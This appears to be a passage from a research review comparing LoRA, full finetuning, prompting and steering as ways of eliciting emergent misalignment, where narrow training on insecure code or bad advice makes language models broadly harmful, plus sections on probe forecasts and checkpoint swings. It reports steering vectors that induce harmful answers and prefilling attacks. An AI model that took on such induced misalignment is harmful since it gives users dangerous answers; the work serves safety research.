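The change of sign between the methods has little to do with insecure code, although Drake and Eberstadt treat it as the more significant half of their main result. Over four runs, full finetuning of the instruct model gave an average cosine of −0.073 on insecure code and −0.065 on secure code. Full finetuning on any code seems to move this model slightly away from P, perhaps because it makes the model write code instead of prose. The positive values are more informative, because rank-32 LoRA on secure code gave a cosine of almost exactly zero. Even there, the comparison somewhat favours LoRA, since Drake and Eberstadt calculated P from the answers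 of LoRA-trained models.

Nghiem and colleagues found no change of sign between LoRA and full finetuning with harmful advice. They measured each model's drift along seven directions, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. The drifts from LoRA and full finetuning had a median cosine similarity of 0.98. High similarity is more likely between two vectors of seven related numbers than between two full sets of activations, but the result is still enough to show that full finetuning doesn't generally move models in the opposite direction from LoRA.

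### Reusing a direction or learning the task separately

Drake and Eberstadt attribute the contrast to capacity. A low-rank update has little room to learn how to write insecure code as a separate skill. Strengthening an existing direction that makes the model generally inclined to cause harm takes less capacity. This makes the model a little more likely to write insecure code, but it also causes broad misalignment. Full finetuning has enough capacity to learn the narrow skill without the broader change. Bad medical advice is already close to the broader behaviour, so a model that fits it well becomes misaligned whichever method is used.

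To test whether the shortcut exists, they pushed the instruct model's activations along P and measured how the training loss changed. Before finetuning, the slope on insecure code was −0.52, so pushing towards misaligned answers lowered the loss. After full finetuning, the slope was −0.004, so the same push barely changed the loss. Both results fit the explanation.

The slope on secure code fits this account less well. It was −0.37, about 70% as steep as the −0.52 slope, so the same shortcut was available there. Yet LoRA finetuning on secure code didn't move the model along P at all. For the account to hold, the difference between the two slopes would have to determine whether training uses the direction, and the account doesn't explain why it would.

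The rank series raises a similar problem. If higher-rank models are less misaligned because they learn the narrow skill separately, they should write more insecure code. The rank-64 model does, but the rank-32 model writes no more of it than the rank-1 model, even though it shows half as much broad misalignment. Each rank was run only once, so this could be chance.

Drake and Eberstadt ruled out one simpler explanation, that full finetuning avoids the effect because its update is too large. They added a penalty on the distance between the new weights and the old ones. With the strongest penalty, the model no longer learned to write insecure code, and the misalignment rate was still only 1.1%.

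They also compared four datasets under full finetuning. The second column gives a separate rating of how openly harmful the training text is, and the third gives the size of the loss slope in the finished model:

| Training data | Harmfulness rating | Loss slope | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48 | 0.150 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
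| Dangerous advice on extreme sports | 66 | 0.106 | 6.4% |

Openly harmful text alone doesn't explain the rates, because the most harmful dataset has the second-lowest rate. The slope ranks all four datasets correctly, but a random ranking would do so one time in 24, and Drake and Eberstadt measured the slopes after training. A model that already gives misaligned answers will depend more on the direction that separates them from aligned ones, so the slope may reflect the misalignment instead of predicting it.

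The effect also depends on the model in ways that capacity doesn't explain. When Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were trained on insecure code, their misalignment rates stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, with no peak at rank 1. Gemma-2-27B learned to write about twice as much insecure code (21% against 10%), but its misalignment rate was only 1.7%, against 0.5% for the comparison model. Domingues and colleagues trained eight newer or different models on insecure code with much the same LoRA settings as Drake and Eberstadt, and the average misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions rounded to zero.

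Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code is closer to broad misalignment for GPT-4o than for Qwen2.5-32B, so full finetuning on it misaligns GPT-4o directly. They acknowledge that they can't measure this. If the distance between a dataset and misalignment can differ for every model, and nobody can measure it beforehand, their account can fit almost any result. Its most testable prediction is that LoRA on openly harmful advice also causes broad misalignment. Many studies confirm this, but most other explanations predict it too.

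### Length, format and strangeness of the training data

The datasets in these comparisons differ in format as well as in how harmful they are. The insecure code dataset consists of code, while the medical, financial and sports datasets consist of advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) tested whether format matters by rewriting datasets in the other format while keeping their content. For example, a question about favourite music became a request for a function that returns a favourite kind of music. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average.

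The difference that Drake and Eberstadt attribute to whether the harm is hidden or open could therefore come partly from format. Full finetuning on insecure code rewritten as advice would separate the two explanations. If the model became misaligned, that would mean full finetuning had seemed safe because of the code format.

Differences in answer length between datasets can also mislead. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, using LoRA at ranks 1 and 32. The first stage produced misalignment at both ranks. About 40 safe examples removed most of it, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. This apparent lasting effect depended on the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model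 again.

Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than researchers had claimed. Their experiments support this conclusion for the recovery, which depended on length, and for an abrupt turning point in the LoRA weights, which appeared only in the first stage of training. The experiments don't undermine the basic effect, which appeared in every setting that began with training on risky advice.

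Training on strange but harmless data can also raise the misalignment score. The model that Gupta and colleagues trained on unpopular tastes scored 5.9%, and one trained on harmless answers about manure, stool samples and similar subjects scored 4.5%. Both are higher than the 3.4% that Drake and Eberstadt found for LoRA on insecure code, although the models and judges differed. Zhang and colleagues found some misalignment even after training on the highest-rated human answers to chemistry questions, though the lowest-rated answers caused more.

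Ordinary harmless data usually has little effect. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced dangerous advice about extreme sports with safe answers to the same questions, the misalignment rate fell from 7.4–26.4%, depending on the model, to less than 0.5%. A low rate is therefore hard to interpret without a matched control. Drake and Eberstadt used secure code as a matched control, so this objection doesn't apply to the difference they found between methods.

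### Harmful examples and instructions in the prompt

Afonin and colleagues (2025) put narrow harmful examples in the prompt without changing the weights. Models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and larger models were usually more susceptible. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't require a weight update, so neither the update's limited capacity nor the forgetting of earlier safety training can be its only cause.

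Whether prompting and finetuning produce the same behaviour is less clear. Li and colleagues compared them using ordinary questions from chatbot users. They measured how far each question was from the insecure-code training data, by comparing the original model's activations on the question with its average activations on the training prompts. They also had a judge rate each answer from 0 (harmless) to 100 (evil). These are averages over four models:

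| Method | Average rating | Correlation between distance and rating |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| Instruction to be evil | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil answers in the prompt | 17.5 | +0.43 |

After finetuning, the models were most harmful on questions that resembled the training data. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 combinations of models and datasets, using questions that tend to draw harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73. They argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization, which weakens with distance from the training data, and that it could have been predicted. The correlations are probably somewhat inflated, because they averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 questions and used the layer with the best result. The pattern is still strong, though, and the correlation was almost absent before finetuning.

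The comparison with prompting is less convincing. A model that has only been told to be evil has never seen the insecure code, so we shouldn't expect its answers to depend on how far a question is from that code. The eight evil answers were replies to Betley and colleagues' questions, which are already broad, so they don't test whether narrow examples in a prompt generalize the way narrow training data does. Testing that would require prompting with examples of insecure code and measuring each question's distance from those examples.

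Prompts can also prevent the effect if they are present during training. Drake and Eberstadt added text to the insecure-code examples describing them as a legitimate security exercise, and trained the instruct model with rank-32 LoRA. The misalignment rate fell from 4.75% to zero. The model also learned less of the narrow task, with the insecure share of its coherent code falling from 28% to 10%. Still, the result shows that training on the same code with the same method can lead to different generalization when a few words change the code's apparent purpose.

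### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, made theirs by finetuning Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code with LoRA. They ran 6,000 coding requests through the original and the finetuned model, and averaged the difference in activations at each layer to get a vector v. They then added it to the original model:

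h′ = h + αv

In the main experiments, α was 3. The steered model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of request tested, including fraud, malware and disinformation. Overall, it gave harmful answers more often than the finetuned model, and its answers contained less stray code. Increasing α strengthened the effect at first, then weakened it as the answers became incoherent.

This is only partly independent evidence, because the vector comes from a finetuned model. A fixed shift in the activations at each layer can reproduce much of what LoRA did. With α = 3, the shift is also three times the average change that finetuning caused, so steering's stronger effect isn't surprising. Cao and colleagues cite better evidence from Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), who found their vector without finetuning the model first. That vector made the model write insecure code and also give harmful answers to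 unrelated questions.

Cao and colleagues also measured something different from Betley and colleagues. Cao and colleagues tested models with requests for harmful help, so a model could score badly just by no longer refusing, whereas emergent misalignment usually means giving harmful answers to harmless questions. Rao and colleagues tried one of the same sets of harmful requests on their misaligned models and saw no strong effect, which suggests that the two failures can occur separately.

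Drake and Eberstadt tested steering on the original eight questions. They took the persona direction from a LoRA-trained instruct model and added it to the base model, which had never seen the insecure code:

| Added to the activations | Misaligned |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55% |
| Random direction of the same length | 0.90% |
| Direction for positive or negative sentiment | 0.38% |
| Persona direction | 3.55% |

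Directions from three other LoRA runs gave an average of 2.8% misaligned answers, compared with 1.1% for random directions. The misaligned answers were spread over all eight questions. The effect is small but specific to this direction, and about as large as the effect of LoRA finetuning on insecure code.

Removing a misalignment direction, or pushing a model away from one, can raise the rate of misaligned answers instead of lowering it. In a 32-billion-parameter model fully finetuned on bad medical advice, removing the model's own persona direction as it answered lowered the rate from 21% to 10%. But when Drake and Eberstadt pushed a 7-billion-parameter model away from its persona direction during the same kind of training, the rate rose from 24% to 50%. They think training overcompensated for the push. Li and colleagues found that removing the misalignment direction of a model trained on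 bad medical advice lowered its rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. Evidently, no single misalignment direction works for every dataset.

### Whether equal rates mean equal behaviour

Two methods could produce the same misalignment rate and still make a model behave differently. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and hallucination. For each, they calculated

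shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 50% of cases before finetuning and 60% afterwards, the shift is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

They finetuned eight models on 13 datasets, producing 104 finetuned models, and compared pairs with the same rate of misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions. In 68% of these pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.2. Finetuning on insecure code gave an average rate of zero on those questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. The rate had a correlation of 0.84 with the average shift in behaviour, so it indicates reasonably well how much a model has changed overall, but it is a poor guide to which behaviours have changed.

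All 104 models used rank-32 LoRA, so the results can't show whether full finetuning, prompts or steering would produce the same mixture of behaviours. They do show that finding the same misalignment rate across methods wouldn't be enough to establish this. Qwen3.8-27B had an average shift of only 0.001, but Domingues and colleagues suspect that LoRA had little influence on it because the adapters reached the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers. Full finetuning would test whether Qwen resists misalignment or this form of LoRA just can't produce it in this model.

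### Which claims depend on the method

Narrow harmful material can make a language model broadly misaligned through LoRA, full finetuning or examples in a prompt, and steering experiments support this claim. Because the claim is about what can happen, one positive result under each method is enough to establish it.

Whether finetuning on insecure code misaligns Qwen2.5-32B depends on the finetuning method. Misalignment appears with LoRA at low ranks and disappears under full finetuning, so neither method alone can establish whether learning insecure code causes wider harm in this model. Neither low-rank LoRA nor full finetuning is more dangerous in general, because their order changed between insecure code on a large Qwen model and a mixture of datasets on smaller models.

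Even the ranking of datasets by the strength of their effect may differ between finetuning methods. Rao and colleagues chose risky financial advice because it had the strongest effect in Turner and colleagues' experiments, most of which used LoRA, but under Drake and Eberstadt's full finetuning it had a much weaker effect than bad medical advice. The models and judges differed too, so the method may not be responsible for the change. A developer who wants to know whether a dataset is safe to train on should still test it with the method, rank and model they intend to use. A trial that uses LoRA to save compute could raise a false alarm about insecure code, and one at a very low rank could miss most of the harm from bad advice.

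## Using one method to predict how another will generalize

If two methods rank tasks the same way, results from one can predict the ranking under the other, even if their scores differ. For example, a probe could show which tasks a finetuned model will do best on, even if the probe always scored lower. Probing and prompting take much less compute than finetuning, so reliable predictions from them would save a lot of it. Reliable predictions would also be evidence that the methods rely on the same structure in the pretrained model.

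In a recent test on 70 kinds of fact, linear probes predicted the results of full finetuning well, and better than prompts did. Predictions of finetuning's side effects have been less accurate. Results under both prompting and finetuning can also change sharply between neighbouring checkpoints of a single pretraining run, which complicates any comparison between methods.

### Early forecasts from probes

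Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, finetuned 25 language models on six standard classification tasks. They also probed each model at all 12 layers for seven linguistic properties, such as tense. Three of the 84 probe accuracies predicted the finetuned scores with 40% to 80% less error than three random numbers did. Finetuning on the six tasks took about 30 GPU hours, whereas probing took 0.7 GPU hours and 1.3 CPU hours.

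Three problems weaken this evidence. For each task, Zhu and colleagues reported the best of about 95,000 possible sets of three accuracies, but they did not run the same search over random numbers. They made 20 of the 25 models by damaging copies of four others with training on scrambled text, so the probes may partly have measured that damage. The finetuned scores were also in-distribution, so they don't show whether probes can predict generalization.

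### Arbitrary labels for known facts

Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested generalization directly in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took 70 relations that models learn in pretraining, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced the answers with arbitrary words. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra", so Paris and Munich would both be labeled "crab". They finetuned models on the new labels for some places and tested them on the others, without telling the models that the labels stood for continents.

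The model can't have learned in pretraining that Munich goes with "crab", and Munich doesn't appear in the finetuning data. Apart from luck, it can get Munich right only if it represents something that Munich shares with Paris and the other places labelled "crab". For this relation, the experiment has four steps:

1. Prompt the pretrained model with "Paris is located in" and check whether it gives "Europe" a higher probability than any other continent. The share of places it gets right is its recall.
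2. Record the activation at the last token of "Paris" in the same prompt, and train a linear probe to predict the continent. The probe's accuracy on places left out of its own training, minus the accuracy of always guessing the commonest continent, is the relation's linear readability.
3. Finetune all the model's weights on sentences like "The emblem of Paris shows the crab". The sentences describe a fictional novel, so they don't contradict anything the model knows. The model sees each fact 80 times, in four wordings.
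4. Ask about Munich in a fifth wording. The model is correct if "crab" is more probable than every other label.

The first two steps use only the places in the finetuning data, so the forecast contains no information about Munich itself.

Mehri and Schütze did this with 11 open models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. All the finetuned models learned their training examples perfectly, so under-training doesn't explain why some relations generalized better than others. For each model, the researchers calculated correlations across the 70 relations:

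| Predictor of accuracy on held-out subjects | Correlation, range over 11 models |
|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Prompted recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Linear readability, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Recall, controlling for linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |
| Linear readability, controlling for all four other properties | 0.70 to 0.82 |

The four properties are recall, the number of possible answers, the number of finetuning subjects, and how often the subjects appear in a large collection of pretraining text. The number of answers matters because guessing is right 20% of the time with five answers and about 1% of the time with 86. Relations with few answers would therefore tend to score higher under both methods, even if the methods had nothing else in common.

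The results barely depended on the labels. On one model, the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 when the researchers replaced the animals with words from 13 other categories, such as artifacts and locations. It also hardly changed when they reassigned the animal names at random.

A model may be able to state that Munich is in Europe and still fail to extend a new label from Paris to Munich. Mehri and Schütze call such facts inert, and facts that do support extending the label active. A researcher who used only prompts to measure what a model knows would miss much of this difference.

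### Wrong answers about Munich

Every label stands for a continent, so the finetuned model's errors are also informative. If it answers "zebra" for Munich, it has in effect placed Munich in Asia. Suppose the probe also ranks Asia first for Munich, while the pretrained model ranks it fifth when prompted. The error then matches the probe's ranking rather than the prompted one.

Mehri and Schütze applied this test to 37,571 errors. They checked whether each wrong answer was among the probe's top three, the prompted model's top three, or the answers suggested by a few other explanations. When several matched, they split the credit between them. The probe's top three received 21.5% of the credit and the prompted model's top three received 11.5%.

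To estimate how many matches would happen by chance, the researchers shuffled each finetuned model's wrong answers among its errors, and the shares fell to 8.8% and 7.3%. The probe's share was therefore about 13 points above chance, and the prompt's was about 4 points above.

The match holds for individual subjects as well as for whole relations, which supports the idea that finetuning builds on the structure the probe detects. But about two-thirds of the credit went to other explanations or to none, so a probe is a weak predictor of which mistake a finetuned model will make.

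### What the probe has in common with finetuning

Some of the probe's advantage over prompted recall may come from its training, since recall involves none. A probe doesn't depend on what its labels are called, so one that learns to sort places into "Europe" and "Asia" has also learned to sort them into "crab" and "zebra". Finetuning trains the model on the same groups of places, so training the probe is a small version of the finetuning task.

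A nonlinear probe, or a prompt containing examples of the new labels, could also be used to predict generalization. If either did so as well as the linear probe, linearity would not explain the linear probe's success. Mehri and Schütze report neither comparison. They also measured how linear each relation already was, without changing its linearity, so their results don't show that linearity causes better generalization.

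They finetuned all the weights in every run and did not test LoRA, so the high correlations have so far been shown only for full finetuning. LoRA might follow the probe even more closely, since its updates are similar to a probe's score, but this is a guess.

### Predicting side effects

Training a model to have one trait can change others. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tried to increase each of 24 traits in turn, including cooperation, sycophancy and power-seeking, and measured the change in the other 23. They used four methods:

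- a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation
- eight examples of the trait in the prompt
- finetuning on 50 examples
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, with a judge model's score for the trait as the reward

Finetuning and GRPO both used rank-32 LoRA. The researchers then calculated how well the side effects of finetuning matched various forecasts, using rank correlations:

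| Forecast of finetuning's side effects | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Finetuning for the same trait on other models | 0.71 |
| Examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 0.67 |
| System prompt on the same model | 0.58 |
| Average side effects of finetuning for other traits | 0.58 |
| GRPO on the same model | 0.42 |
| Examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B (instruction-tuned) | 0.16 |

Finetuning a different model gave a better forecast than using a different method on the same model. This is partly because all the models trained on the same examples, but the result still suggests that the choice of method can matter as much as the choice of model.

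The system prompt predicted finetuning's side effects no better than assuming they are the same for every trait, although the two figures cover slightly different sets of models. Much of what finetuning did was independent of the trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, it tended to move the model back towards its base version. Examples in a prompt don't change the weights and may not have this effect, which could be one reason they predicted finetuning so badly for the instruction-tuned model. The examples also failed to produce the intended trait in six of 24 attempts on that model, and Hunter and colleagues excluded those attempts.

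Each combination of trait, method and model had only one run, so some of the disagreement between methods is probably noise. But the finetuning results correlated highly between models, which limits how noisy they can be. GRPO's side effects on a model were also more predictable from GRPO on other models (0.63) than from finetuning on the same model.

### The scale at which an ability appears

The elicitation method also affects how capable a model seems to need to be before it can do a task at all. On some benchmarks, language models score near chance until they reach a certain scale and then start to improve, which researchers call emergence. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) compared the point of emergence under few-shot prompting and full finetuning, using checkpoints from three sizes of OpenLLaMA, an open language model. It measured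 scale by pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text.

They describe accuracy on a task by

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the accuracy before emergence and A sets how quickly accuracy rises afterwards. E is the loss at which the ability emerges. As long as L is above E, accuracy stays at B.

Finetuning raised E on both MMLU and GSM8K, so the ability appeared in weaker models. More finetuning data raised it further. Snell and colleagues model the shift as

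E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of finetuning examples, and k, α and C are constants that they fit to the results of many finetuning runs. To predict when the ability will emerge under prompting, they set D to the number of examples in the prompt.

Suppose k = 0.005, α = 2 and C = 1.8, with natural logarithms. E is then about 1.81 for a prompt with five examples and 1.99 after finetuning on 500. A model with a pretraining loss of 1.95 would score above chance after finetuning but at chance when prompted, so someone who only prompted it would report that the ability had not emerged yet.

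Snell and colleagues fitted the formula using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which scored at or near chance when prompted, and checked the predictions against the larger models:

| Task | Predicted loss at emergence | Actual loss at emergence | Largest successful lead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |
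| CoLA (judging grammaticality) | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |

The last column comes from repeating the forecast without the later checkpoints. For MMLU, the first model past the point of emergence was pretrained with 4.3 times as much compute as the best model used in the earliest successful forecast.

Snell and colleagues count a forecast as successful if it is within 0.1 of the actual loss. This margin is generous, since by their figures it is the difference in loss between the Llama 2 models with 13 and 34 billion parameters. The errors in the table are all below 0.1, but the method can fail badly with less data. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out the last checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985.

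On MMLU, rank-1 LoRA moved the point of emergence about as far as full finetuning did. Adding five examples to the prompt made no meaningful difference, and neither did prefix tuning, which trains a few extra vectors that the frozen model can attend to. The shift therefore seems to depend more on whether the model's own weights change than on how many parameters are trained, although Snell and colleagues did not try prompts with hundreds of examples.

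A claim that models gain an ability at a certain scale is incomplete unless it names the elicitation method. Snell and colleagues leave open whether finetuning elicited an ability the weaker models already had or taught them a new one. The effect of more data doesn't settle this, because more examples could help with either.

### Swings between neighbouring checkpoints

These forecasts assume that a model's performance changes smoothly as its pretraining loss falls. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found that performance can swing back and forth when a test contains a shortcut. They studied pretraining checkpoints from two open model families, OLMo3 and Apertus.

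One test gives the model solved arithmetic problems whose answers count upwards, such as 8 − 7 = 1, then 1 + 1 = 2, then 192 − 189 = 3. The next question is 68 − 60. A model that does the subtraction answers 8, and one that continues the count answers 4. OLMo3-32B was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Each of the later two checkpoints had only about 1% more training than the one before it.

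Other prompted tests showed similar swings. In one, Wen and colleagues gave the model about 90 minor biographical facts about a historical figure without naming the person. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, OLMo3-32B could name the person about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions about the person's life varied between 20% and 95% across neighbouring checkpoints.

Wen and colleagues finetuned a series of checkpoints on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed Python function, then asked what the function was. They did the same with an unnamed city and its distances from other cities. Accuracy on both tests also swung between checkpoints. Finetuning on insecure code made some checkpoints more likely to choose misaligned answers and others slightly less likely, and the direction changed several times across the series. They do not report whether they used LoRA or full finetuning.

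They checked several simpler explanations for the swings:

- The evaluations might be noisy in general. But accuracy on ten ordinary datasets, including mathematics problems and sentiment, was stable over the same pretraining runs. The results in the main tests are also averages over four random seeds.
- Pass-or-fail scoring might exaggerate small changes. But the swings also appeared in the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers.
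- The optimizer might be jumping around between updates. But one more training step hardly changed the model's answers, even at a high learning rate. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them.

These controls make it unlikely that the swings are measurement error, but they don't show that OLMo3-32B lost the ability to subtract and then regained it. Every question in the counting test can trigger the same error, counting instead of calculating, so a moderate change in the balance between the two could flip nearly all the answers at once.

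Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for the model's limited capacity, and that recent pretraining data determines which prevails. In a small test, they continued pretraining one checkpoint on data chosen to favour either calculating or counting. Performance stabilised in the intended direction, but kept swinging when the data was chosen at random.

### Using prompts to choose a checkpoint

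If prompted tests show which checkpoints generalize well, they might also predict which will do so after further training. Wen and colleagues picked two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one that did consistently well on their prompted tests and one that did consistently badly. They finetuned both on mathematics and tested them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Separately, they gave both some general training, including a little safety data, and tested them with prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue.

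| Checkpoint | Prompted tests | GPQA after mathematics training | Robustness to prefilling attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 trillion tokens | Good | 36.3% | 53% |
| 4.9 trillion tokens | Bad | 29.8% | 21% |

The earlier checkpoint did better on both tests. It also did better than the final pretraining checkpoint and one with a further stage of training, so a developer who took the last checkpoint would have missed it. When Wen and colleagues sampled more checkpoints around the original two, the one at 4.5 trillion tokens was still the best.

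The results are promising, but comparing one good and one bad checkpoint can't show how accurate such forecasts usually are. Most checkpoints are also harder to classify than these two. Across checkpoints, accuracy on one set of film reviews with reversed labels correlated at only 0.43 with accuracy on another such set, and barely at all with accuracy at sorting texts by topic. Larger models were more consistent across datasets, though the correlations were still usually low.

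Wen and colleagues also tried to predict generalization from general measures of complexity, such as how many directions a checkpoint's activations spread over. The same measure could have a strong positive correlation with accuracy at one layer and a strong negative one at another. With the best layer chosen for each dataset, average correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.56, but a random measure reached 0.4 when its layers were chosen the same way. Mehri and Schütze's probe may have worked better because it tests for the particular distinction the task requires.

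### Comparisons that use a single checkpoint

Most studies that compare elicitation methods use one released checkpoint of each model. If each method's results can change sharply and independently between checkpoints, the difference between methods can too. If finetuning had scored 60% on the counting test at all three neighbouring checkpoints, prompting would have been 21 points better at the first, 60 points worse at the second and 22 points better at the third. Three research groups that each tested a different one of these checkpoints could then disagree about which method generalizes better, even though all had measured it correctly.

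Repeating the adaptation with new random seeds doesn't solve this, because every run starts from the same pretrained weights. For example, the contrast between LoRA and full finetuning on insecure code held over several runs on Qwen2.5-32B, but nobody has tested it on that model's earlier checkpoints. Since the effect of insecure code changed sign during OLMo3's pretraining, the contrast could be specific to the released Qwen checkpoint.

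The risk that a finding depends on the choice of checkpoint is smaller when the finding holds across many models. Mehri and Schütze tested each model at one checkpoint, but 11 models gave nearly the same correlation, which would be unlikely if it depended on where pretraining stopped. The risk also seems smaller for ordinary benchmarks, where Wen and colleagues found stable accuracy and Snell and colleagues could fit a smooth curve. It is greatest for tests that set a shortcut against the intended rule, which researchers often use to measure out-of-distribution generalization. For models with public intermediate checkpoints, researchers could repeat a prompted or probed comparison on a few checkpoints near the final one to see whether the difference between methods is stable, which would take little extra work.
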